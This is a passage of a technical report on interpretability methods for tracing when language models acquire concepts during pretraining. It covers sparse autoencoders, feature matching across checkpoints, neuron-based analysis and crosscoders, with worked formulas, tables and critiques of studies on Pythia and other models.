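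The researchers also measured how many directions the individual differences occupy. They subtracted the average difference, computed the singular values of what remained, and divided each by their sum to get shares s_k. The effective rank is

exp(−Σ s_k log s_k)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 1.18. For all five types of grammar, the effective rank was low at step 100, fluctuated during the lag and was higher afterwards. The researchers interpret this as grammatical information spreading over more directions. They removed the average difference first, so the effective rank measures how the pairs vary around that average. The rise could partly come from the model representing individual words in more detail.

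The researchers measured how much each head attends from the word that must agree to the earlier word that determines its form, at step 100 and at the step when unexposed pairs reached 80%. This attention increased in only a few heads. For "this sketch", one head in an early layer shifted from attending mostly to "Raymond" to attending more to "this". For subject-verb agreement, the largest increases were in later layers. Many other heads attended less to the relevant word.

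These heads are reasonable candidates for carrying out the grammar, but the researchers chose them from 64 heads because their attention had risen most, and didn't remove them to test their effect. They also used the difference vectors only as a diagnostic, not for steering. The experiment therefore shows when representation and attention changed relative to the improvement in accuracy, but not which of these changes the model relied on.

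### Steering a network that groks

A brief search found no study that applies steering vectors to a network before and after it groks. The modular-addition network seems a natural place to try this, since researchers know how its finished circuit works. A mean-difference vector would suit only some interventions, because it could push the network toward one particular answer but could not raise every answer by one.

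On the circle that represents the numbers from 0 to 112, the shift from each number to the next points in a different direction, and the last shift leads from 112 back to 0. The shifts form a closed loop, so their average, the mean-difference vector, would be zero in a network that represents every number perfectly. Raising all the answers by one would require rotating the hidden states, which adding a fixed vector cannot do.

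## Sparse autoencoders trained checkpoint by checkpoint

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without first choosing a property to look for, as they must when fitting a probe or computing a steering vector. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rebuild each of a model's hidden states from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers then read the texts that activate each direction, or feature, to work out what it stands for. Doing this at a series of checkpoints could show which concepts a model acquires and when, including concepts nobody thought to test for. The main difficulty is telling whether a feature at one checkpoint is the same as a feature at the next.

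### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns a hidden state h into one activation for each feature i:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · (h − b) + c_i)

where e_i, b and c_i are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state as

ĥ = b + Σ f_i d_i

where d_i is the feature's direction. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

averaged over many hidden states. The second term makes activations costly, so most of them end up at zero. Researchers usually fix every d_i at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

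The TopK variant drops the penalty. It keeps the K largest activations, sets the rest to zero and minimises only the squared error.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.71, −0.71). With no offsets and e_i equal to d_i, the hidden state (2, 0.1) gets scores of 2, 0.1 and −1.49. The ReLU version keeps the first two and rebuilds the state exactly. TopK with K = 1 keeps only the first and returns (2, 0), with a squared error of 0.01.

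Real dictionaries also have more directions than the hidden state has dimensions. This reflects the superposition hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving the concepts overlapping directions, which works because few concepts are active at once.

### Which feature is which

An SAE's features have no natural order. If we swap features 12 and 4,000 together with their weights, the SAE computes the same thing. So when researchers fit one SAE to the checkpoint at step 1,000 and another to the checkpoint at step 2,000, feature 12 in the first need not correspond to feature 12 in the second. They have to match features between the two SAEs before they can track any of them across checkpoints.

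The usual way to match features between checkpoints is to compare their decoder directions by cosine similarity. Matching each feature to the nearest direction can give two features the same counterpart, as in this invented example.

| | New feature 1 | New feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old feature 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Old feature 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Both old features are most similar to new feature 1. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs old feature 1 with new feature 2 and old feature 2 with new feature 1, for a total of 1.4, compared with 1.0 for the alternative.

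Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used this algorithm to compare SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even with nine such SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

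Many of the unmatched features were interpretable, so they weren't just noise. The overlap shrank when the dictionary was larger or more features were active at once, and grew with longer SAE training. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Earlier work on smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features recurred.

If only 30% of SAE features match between step 50,000 and step 100,000, the model may not have changed at all, because two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint might agree no better. Researchers need to measure that same-checkpoint agreement as a baseline before they attribute a mismatch to changes in the model.

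Using the same seed at every checkpoint doesn't solve the problem, because a shared starting point could make the dictionaries look alike. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed to initialise all the SAEs in a public collection for its Gemma 2 models, and they think other researchers' success at matching features between layers probably depended on this.

The disagreement between seeds may be less serious than it seems. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Gerasimov and colleagues which found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that recur between seeds. Different SAEs may therefore find the same region of the hidden state but divide it up differently. That would be reassuring for claims about the region, but not for claims that a particular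 feature formed at a particular step.

### Six dictionaries for a bilingual model

One way to avoid matching features across checkpoints is to compare the overall mix of features at each one. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (*How LLMs Learn*, 2025) did this for a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained mostly on English and Japanese. They trained a separate TopK SAE at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240 (the end of training). Each SAE had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time, and was trained on middle-layer hidden states from Wikipedia text, half English and half Japanese. They scaled every hidden state to the same length so that growing norms couldn't affect the comparison.

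They labelled a feature English or Japanese if the texts that activated it most were at least 90% in that language, and mixed otherwise. For the first 100 features at each checkpoint, they also judged by hand whether each one responded to a single token, to a shared meaning ("cat" and its Japanese equivalent), to related meanings ("cat" and "dog") or to nothing they could identify.

Most features were mixed-language at the start. By the middle of the series, more were specific to one language, and then the share of mixed-language features rose again. Features for individual tokens became more common up to the middle checkpoints, and features for meanings became more common after that. For example, one feature at step 10,000 responded to "known" in phrases like "also known as", while one in the finished model responded to passages in either language that define a term.

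The first and last checkpoints would look similar from the language labels alone. Early mixed features responded to scattered, unrelated tokens, while late ones responded to the same meaning in both languages. The researchers could tell them apart only by reading the texts.

Inaba and colleagues conclude that the model learned each language separately before connecting them, and learned tokens before concepts. The results support that order but give only a rough idea of when each change happened. Step 10,000 is 1% of the way through training and the next checkpoint is at 10%, so a change between them could have been sudden or gradual. The hand-labelled samples are also small. If 30 of 100 features fall in a category, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. The shares may be fairly robust to the choice of seed, though, since two dictionaries can contain different features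 but similar proportions of each kind.

### Starting each dictionary from the last one

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced SAE-Track in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* to follow individual features. They train the first SAE from random weights on the model's first checkpoint, then continue training a copy on hidden states from the next checkpoint, and repeat this through the last one. The feature numbering carries over because feature 12 at each checkpoint starts from the weights of feature 12 at the previous one.

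It also requires much less training. On Pythia-410M, the first SAE used 300 million tokens, the next four used 5 million each and the rest used 15 million each. The SAEs covered every checkpoint up to step 22,000 and every fifth one after that, 57 in all. Together they used 1.1 billion tokens, compared with 17.1 billion if each had needed as many as the first.

The method relies on hidden states changing little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove that one step of gradient descent moves a hidden state by at most about ηLG, where η is the learning rate, G limits the size of the gradient and L limits how sharply the hidden state responds to the weights. But the checkpoints are mostly 1,000 or 5,000 steps apart, so the bound on the change between them is thousands of times looser. The proof makes the method reasonable but doesn't guarantee that it works for saved checkpoints.

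A feature's meaning can change during training even though its index stays the same. For example, one feature responded to the word "firm" throughout training. At the first checkpoint it responded to both "hold firm" and "oil firm", but by the end, in the examples that activated it most strongly, the word always meant a company, usually a law firm. In a sample of 256 features, some kept their meaning, some shifted to another, and some started as noise and gradually settled on a token or concept.

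### A progress measure for features

Xu and colleagues also measured how gradually features form. They take a feature from the final SAE and find the 25 inputs that activate it most. At each earlier checkpoint t, they compute the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of those inputs (300 pairs) and subtract the average for randomly chosen inputs:

M_i(t) = S_i(t) − S_random(t)

Suppose the average similarity between a feature's inputs rises from 0.35 at step 0 to 0.80 at the end of training, while the average for random inputs falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The measure, which is the difference between the two averages, rises from 0.05 to 0.55 because the hidden states for that concept have gathered in one region.

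The measure was high from the start for features that respond to a single token, but for more abstract features it started low, rose and then levelled off. Most of the curves were smooth, which the researchers take as evidence that features usually form gradually.

This version of the measure has the advantage of not depending on the early SAEs, since it uses only the final SAE's inputs and the model's hidden states. But like restricted loss in the modular-addition network, it starts from the finished model, so it can't detect a feature that formed early and later disappeared. It may also be biased towards late dates, because the researchers chose inputs that strongly activate a feature at the last checkpoint. Choosing inputs at a middle checkpoint and tracking them through earlier and later ones would show how large this bias is.

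The random baseline can also distort the measure. In one small GPT-2 model, nearly all hidden states pointed in the same direction at an early stage. If random inputs have a similarity of 0.99, the measure can't exceed 0.01, however well a feature has formed, so the resulting dip isn't evidence about any particular concept.

SAE-Track and the bilingual study disagree about which features exist at the start of training. Xu and colleagues found token-level features in the untrained model, while Inaba and colleagues found mainly incoherent features in the earliest checkpoints and an increase in token-level ones later. Layer depth seems unlikely to explain the difference, because although the main SAE-Track results come from layer 4 of 24, the progress measure gave similar results in layers 8 to 20. The type of SAE and the selection of features may matter more. The TopK SAE has to use exactly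 32 features for every token, however little there is to describe, and Xu and colleagues left out features that rarely activated. Neither study tested these explanations, so it is still unclear when token-level features appear in language models.

### Directions that keep moving

Xu and colleagues compared each feature's decoder direction during training with its final direction. The similarity was low at first, rose rapidly and then levelled off at a high value. Many directions kept changing after the feature's meaning had settled. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues saw a similar pattern with probes, whose directions kept changing after accuracy had levelled off.

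The comparison itself produces some of this pattern, because the similarity has to reach 1 at the last checkpoint, where each direction is compared with itself. Even random drift at a constant rate would produce a rising curve. If each direction has a cosine of 0.98 with the one before and the changes are unrelated, its cosine with the final direction is 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36 at 50 checkpoints from the end and 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82 at ten. Random drift wouldn't produce a long plateau near 1, though, so the plateau is better evidence than the rise that features stabilise.

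The researchers also ran the procedure backwards, from the finished model to the untrained one, and got similar results. This makes it unlikely that early features had used up the dictionary's capacity. But in both directions each SAE started from a neighbouring checkpoint's SAE, so some of the continuity could come from the method. Repeatedly continuing an SAE's training on a single checkpoint would show how far its directions drift when the model doesn't change.

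### How a circle becomes many features

We know what an SAE ought to find in the modular-addition network. For each frequency, the network places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle. The position on the circle is one variable, but a sparse dictionary can't represent it with one direction.

Suppose the dictionary has n directions, evenly spaced around the circle, and only one can be active at a time. Each point uses the nearest direction, which is at most π/n away. If the angle between them is φ, the best reconstruction misses by sin φ. Averaging sin²φ over all angles from −π/n to π/n gives the share of variance left unexplained:

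½ (1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n))

| Features per circle | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

Doubling the number of features per circle cuts the error to about a quarter, so an SAE with spare capacity can keep lowering its error by using more of them. The five frequencies would take up 40 features at eight per circle and 80 at 16, even though the network would be the same.

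These features would also be hard to recognise. At frequency 14, neighbouring points on the circle are numbers that differ by 8, because 14 × 8 is one less than 113. Of eight features, the one centred on 0 would respond to 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 56, and to 57, 65, 73 and so on up to 105. Someone reading that list without knowing the circuit could easily dismiss the feature as noise.

If two features can be active at once, four directions (up, down, left and right) can reconstruct every point on the circle perfectly. But the ReLU version penalizes the sum of the activations, which averages 1.27 with these four directions and is at most 1 with a single nearby direction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that the loss of ReLU SAEs trained on a circle kept falling as they covered the circle with more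 features, up to dozens.

They worry that this could crowd out rarer concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct ones, because most of the rest represented one common curved variable. It is unknown whether real SAEs behave like this. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped improving early and didn't tile the shape. In an ideal modular-addition embedding, all the numbers are equally far from the centre, so the tiling result is more relevant here.

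The circle also makes feature matching ambiguous. Rotating all eight directions by one number's width leaves the reconstruction just as good, so two seeds could settle on different rotations. Each direction would then be at most 22.5 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of at least 0.92. At the usual threshold of 0.7, the features would count as shared, even though as few as half of the numbers that activate one would activate the other.

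SAEs have rarely been used on networks that grok, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which uses them to measure superposition, includes such a run. The network learns addition modulo 53 from 40% of the possible pairs, with 100 checkpoints over 25,000 steps. The number of features in use is natural to track in such a run. In the modulo-113 network, for example, we might expect it to fall from 113 (one for each memorised number) to 40 as the circles form. A fall would be a sign of structure, but its size would depend on how finely the SAE divides each circle.

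### In-context learning in a finished model

Researchers have learned more from SAEs about how in-context learning works than about how it develops. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding for In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) studied a finished model, Gemma 1 2B. Some features activated where an example in the prompt completed a task. Others encoded which task to do next, and adding their directions to the hidden state could make the model perform the task without any examples. The first kind influenced the second through the attention and MLP layers.

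This splits the process into two parts, detecting a task and carrying it out, which could form at different times. Pythia's function-vector heads became noticeable only at around step 16,000, and the model might have learned to detect tasks well before it could carry them out. Testing this would require finding both kinds of feature at many checkpoints, not just in the finished model, and then removing them to see when the model began to depend on them.

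### Scores that random dictionaries nearly match

The standard scores are a weak guide to whether a dictionary is any good. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost exclusively the most common ones.

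This could distort estimates of when a model learns a concept. The model might represent the concept weakly for thousands of steps before its activations are strong enough for the SAE to learn a feature for it. The concept would then appear to form at that later point.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts held at or near their random starting values. In one version they froze the encoder, in another the decoder, and in a third they kept each decoder direction's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

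| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction, whereas a random direction in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with any given concept. The results show that good scores can't establish that SAE features are the model's own, but they don't show that the features are meaningless.

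Researchers have observed that an SAE's loss levels off early in training, while its decoder directions are still close to where they started. If this also happens when SAE-Track starts an SAE from the previous checkpoint's weights, the features may look stable partly because the SAE could reach a low loss without moving them much.

Untrained models are another useful baseline. SAEs fitted to transformers with random weights also produce interpretable features, as Xu and colleagues saw at Pythia's first checkpoint. Text already has a lot of structure, which a random network may preserve, and the network may even increase the overlap between features. As with probes, only what goes beyond the step 0 result can count as learned. This check matters much more for a feature that responds to the word "century" than for one that responds to the same idea in English and Japanese.

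Training SAEs on more data helps, but not enough to settle which features are real. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using the same definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose.

| Training tokens | Shared with reference, ReLU | Shared with reference, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
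| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but almost none of the BatchTopK features matched. An SAE can therefore seem fully trained, judging by its loss, long before its individual features are reproducible.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features under certain conditions. Two of these are that training finds the best dictionary and that there is only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its features. The circle violates the second condition because every rotation by one number's width is equally good, so no amount of data would single one out.

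### Following the model's own neurons

Researchers can avoid the matching problem by studying neurons, the hidden units of a model's MLP layers. For each token, a neuron computes one number, multiplies its output weight vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. Training changes a neuron's weights but not its index, so neuron 300 in layer 5 is the same unit at every checkpoint.

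Many researchers gave up on neurons because individual ones often seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that this was mostly a mistake. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that about 7% more have two related jobs. The essay calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job.

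Other work supports parts of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a Qwen model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But they also found some neurons that were hard to reduce to one meaning.

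*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output, not only what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel, so it makes the same contribution for inputs that have little in common.

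A sparser model isn't necessarily simpler to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the loss to rise by 2.9% in each. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token, so a full account of one prediction gets longer as models grow.

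Most of this evidence comes from finished models, but some of it concerns how neurons change during training. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A fixed index therefore lets researchers find the same unit at each checkpoint, but they still have to read its inputs and outputs each time because its function can change. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used the fixed index to compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning reused functions from pretraining. The same comparison would work between any two checkpoints of one run, but not between runs with different initial weights, where neurons with the same index could have unrelated functions.

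In modular addition, neurons may be easier to follow than SAE features. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how several frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network until one dominates. Which one dominates depends on each frequency's initial strength and how well its phases line up. Researchers could plot each neuron's frequencies at every checkpoint to see when one becomes dominant, without training an SAE. However, the circle for each frequency would still be spread over many neurons, and neurons alone wouldn't show what the attention heads contribute.

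## Crosscoders: one dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once, so researchers don't have to match features between separately trained sparse autoencoders. The checkpoints share one set of feature activations for each input, but each has its own decoder directions. Each feature therefore keeps the same number at every checkpoint, and researchers can plot how its strength changes during training.

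Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from Anthropic that they describe as preliminary. They designed it to compare layers within a model or one model with another, and later studies applied it to pretraining.

### One code, many decoders

Suppose we run the same text through every checkpoint, and let h^t be the hidden state at checkpoint t for a given token. The activation of feature i is

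f_i = ReLU(Σ_t e_i^t · h^t + c_i)

where e_i^t is the feature's encoder direction for checkpoint t. The sum runs over all the checkpoints, so the finished model's hidden state helps determine whether a feature counts as active at step 512. Each checkpoint then rebuilds its own hidden state from the shared activations:

ĥ^t = b^t + Σ_i f_i d_i^t

Training minimises

Σ_t ‖h^t − ĥ^t‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_i f_i ‖d_i^t‖

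A crosscoder's decoder vectors can vary in length, unlike those of an ordinary SAE, so the penalty has to include their lengths. Researchers read the length ‖d_i^t‖, called the decoder norm, as the strength of feature i at checkpoint t.

A feature's decoder norms are meaningful only relative to each other across checkpoints. If we double the feature's activations and halve all its decoder vectors, neither term of the loss changes. Researchers therefore usually divide each feature's norms by their maximum. The shape of the resulting curve is meaningful, but its height can't be used to compare features.

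### What the penalty does to absent and weak features

Take two checkpoints and one feature, whose activation is 1 whenever a certain concept appears in the text. At a given checkpoint, the concept adds a vector of length s to the hidden state. If the decoder direction points the same way and has norm u, that checkpoint contributes

(s − u)² + λu

to the loss. This is smallest at u = s − λ/2, or at u = 0 if s is below λ/2. Suppose the concept is missing at the early checkpoint and has s = 2 at the later one. With λ = 0.5, the norms are 0 and 1.75, so the feature correctly appears to have formed between them.

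The reconstruction error alone would give zero when s is exactly zero, but s rarely is, because texts that share a concept usually have other things in common too. The penalty removes the small nonzero values that result, but it also removes real but weak concepts.

| Length the concept adds (s) | Decoder norm with penalty 0.5u | Decoder norm with penalty 0.5 tanh(u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
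| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.98 |

If a concept grows steadily from the start of training, its norm stays at zero until s passes 0.25, so the feature seems to form later than it did. The last column uses a penalty that levels off for large contributions, which lets strong features keep nearly their full length, but the weak one still disappears.

### Concepts that only look new

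Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found this problem when comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They looked for features with a decoder norm near zero in the base model, which would suggest that chat training had created them. A crosscoder with the standard penalty produced 3,176 such features, but most were not specific to the chat model.

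Some resulted from what the researchers call complete shrinkage, where the concept exists in the base model but the penalty has reduced the feature's decoder norm for that model to zero. Others resulted from latent decoupling, where other features already represent the concept in the base model. If a concept has strength 1 in both models, one shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, one with a decoder only for the base model and one only for the chat model, also add 2. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and using two separate features makes it look as if an old concept vanished and a new one replaced it.

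To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly new feature j and find the multiple β of its chat direction that best fits the base model's hidden states:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f_j d_j^chat − h^base‖²

They compute β_chat the same way and divide the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Repeating the test on the part of the hidden state that the crosscoder failed to rebuild reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the rebuilt part reveals decoupling.

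Their remedy is BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest contributions in each batch of inputs and doesn't penalize their size. A duplicate feature therefore takes up one of a limited number of places. In the resulting crosscoder, relative decoder norms correlated well with the two ratios (0.87 for shrinkage and 0.73 for decoupling).

To test whether the features also mattered for behaviour, they added chat features to the base model's hidden states, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far its predictions were from the real chat model's. Near the start of a response, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. With the standard penalty, ranking features by norm didn't pick out the important ones.

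Any comparison of checkpoints can suffer from the same errors. In the preliminary work *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and respond to unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A feature found at only one checkpoint may have the same problem.

### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

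Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to pretraining in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They studied the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints, 20 of them before step 10,000. Their largest dictionary for the smaller model had 98,304 features and needed about 4.8 billion encoder and decoder weights, about 30 times as many as the model has. It reconstructed the hidden states about as well as separate SAEs.

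They used a penalty that levels off (last column of the table above) and replaced ReLU with a gate. A feature counts as active at checkpoint t only if its input to the gate, multiplied by its decoder norm at t, exceeds a learned threshold. The same token can therefore activate a feature late in training but not early. As a side effect, absent features keep small positive norms, so the researchers ignored norms below 0.3 when measuring how long features last.

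Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the untrained network, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at different times later, some abruptly and some gradually. In the first two layers, most features were present from initialisation.

The turning point near step 1,000 also appeared in two other Pythia-160M runs with different random seeds and in a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford. It appeared again when the text was different and when there were only 16 checkpoints, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one dictionary. Its timing is approximate, because Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000.

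Most of the later-forming features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) are at step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed in that period and lasted that long survived almost to the end of training.

A decoder norm can also change for reasons unrelated to the feature. In the GPT-2 run, features from initialisation seemed to grow at first because position information dominated the earliest hidden states. The researchers had scaled every checkpoint to the same average norm, which made everything else in those states look small. After such scaling, the norm measures a feature's share of the hidden state, not its absolute size.

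### Directions before and after step 1,000

Ge and colleagues also compared the decoder directions of the later-forming features across checkpoints. Each feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly perpendicular to its direction afterward. The directions then rotated more slowly, and the final ones still resembled those from shortly after step 1,000.

The right angle is weaker evidence of a reorganisation than it seems, because these features had norms close to zero before step 1,000, and a vector with almost no length can point nearly anywhere. The right angle may only reflect that the features didn't exist yet. A better test would be to measure the rotation of features that were strong both before and after step 1,000.

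There is stronger evidence that decoder norms reflect something in the model. For each feature and checkpoint, the researchers fitted a linear probe to predict whether the feature was active. The probe's error and the decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.87, so features with larger norms tended to be easier to decode. Like probes, decoder norms therefore mostly show when information becomes available, not when the model starts to use it.

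A comparison with probes suggests that the norms may lag. The probes in *Learning to Read Out* could already distinguish singular from plural subjects at step 512. Those probes used the last hidden state, while the crosscoders used a middle layer, so the two timings aren't strictly comparable. But a penalty that removes weak features would cause such a delay.

### Complexity and the date of induction

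To see whether complex features form later, Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme across varied contexts). The ratings correlated at 0.309 with the training step at which each feature peaked. The relationship is probably real (p = 0.002), but complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in timing.

They also used simple rules to find familiar types of feature in Pythia-6.9B. Previous-token features, which respond to whatever follows a particular token, arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. They classed a feature as an induction feature if it activated when a pair of tokens was repeated but not when the pair first appeared. Induction features mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features for specific contexts.

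This order fits the induction circuit, which relies on previous-token heads. But the date for induction is about ten times later than the dates found by studying attention heads, which are around steps 1,000 to 3,000.

Another of their results suggests an explanation. In the largest dictionary for Pythia-160M, they found three features that respond to long stretches of repeated text and contribute to copying. These features replace one another during training, with almost exactly one active at every checkpoint after step 2,000. Someone who looked only at the last feature would date induction far too late, because the concept had been there since about step 2,000.

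The researchers call this temporal feature splitting and argue that it should be rare because it wastes features. Their penalty does not discourage splitting, though, because it adds a separate term for each feature and checkpoint, just as the standard penalty does in the decoupling example. Only the limited size of the dictionary works against splitting, which would explain why larger dictionaries had more of it. The researchers suggest that the activation pattern also changes slightly over time, so the successive features may not be exact duplicates.

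### Linking features to a task

To find which features matter for a task, Ge and colleagues used attribution. Consider "The teachers near the desk", which should continue with "are". Let m be the score of "are" minus the score of "is", and let x̃ be the same sentence with "teacher". Feature i gets the score

(f_i(x) − f_i(x̃)) × ∂m/∂f_i

If a plural feature has an activation of 4 on "teachers" and 0 on "teacher", and raising it by 1 raises m by 0.3, its score is 1.2. The slope (0.3 here) can change between the two activations, so the researchers averaged it over ten points in between, a method known as integrated gradients.

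In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark phrases like "near the desk", or the end of such phrases, appeared later. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different points in training, so the model's accuracy on sentences with such phrases depended on different features over time.

Attribution only estimates a feature's effect, so the researchers also tested features by removing them. Removing a few tens of the highest-scoring features disrupted agreement, and keeping only those features largely restored it. Random features had far less effect in both tests. The exception was a task with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where removing the top features hurt performance but keeping only those features didn't restore it. Ge and colleagues ranked features by their average score over all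 the checkpoints, which could miss a feature that mattered only briefly.

### Statistics first, features later

If few new features form before step 1,000, something else must make the loss fall so quickly in that period. Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. They call this period the statistical learning phase and the period after it the feature learning phase.

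They compared the model's predictions with the actual frequencies of single tokens and token pairs in 10 million tokens of text. The gap between predictions and frequencies became small early in training for both single tokens and pairs. Over the same period, the training loss approached the lowest value a model could reach using only such frequencies. This is the stronger part of the argument because it doesn't depend on the crosscoder.

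They also measured how much room each feature has to itself:

D_i = ‖d_i‖² / Σ_j (d̂_i · d_j)²

where d̂_i is d_i scaled to length 1. Two perpendicular features of equal length score 1 each, while two that point the same way score 0.5 each. The total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. The researchers think the model compresses its original features to make room for new ones.

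The order of the two phases is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show that one must finish before the other can start. Even a model that only predicts the next token from the current one must represent the current token, and the features present at initialisation largely do that. The first phase is better described as a time when the model needs few new features. Pythia's learning rate also stops rising at step 1,430, which could affect when new features become strong enough for the crosscoder to detect.

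### Which features matter at three checkpoints

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used fewer checkpoints and asked when each feature starts to affect the model's answers. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about 1 billion parameters. For Pythia, they chose checkpoints where the hidden states or accuracy on subject-verb agreement changed sharply, at 128 million tokens (step 64), 1 billion (step 512) and 4 billion (step 2,000), plus the end of training at 286 billion (step 143,000).

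Let m be the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one. A feature's indirect effect (IE) is the change in m when its activation is set to zero, so a positive value means that the feature was helping. The relative indirect effect compares two checkpoints:

RelIE_i = |IE_i at checkpoint 2| / (|IE_i at checkpoint 1| + |IE_i at checkpoint 2|)

With three checkpoints, each one's share is its effect divided by the total. For example, effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 give shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Because the formula ignores signs, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks evenly shared between them.

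The researchers estimated these effects with integrated gradients and checked them by removing the top ten features for each task one at a time. They calculated how well two measures predicted which checkpoint a removal would hurt more. The relative decoder norm uses the same formula with norms in place of effects.

| Pythia-1B checkpoints | Relative decoder norm | Relative indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
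| 128 million and 1 billion tokens | 0.71 | 0.96 |
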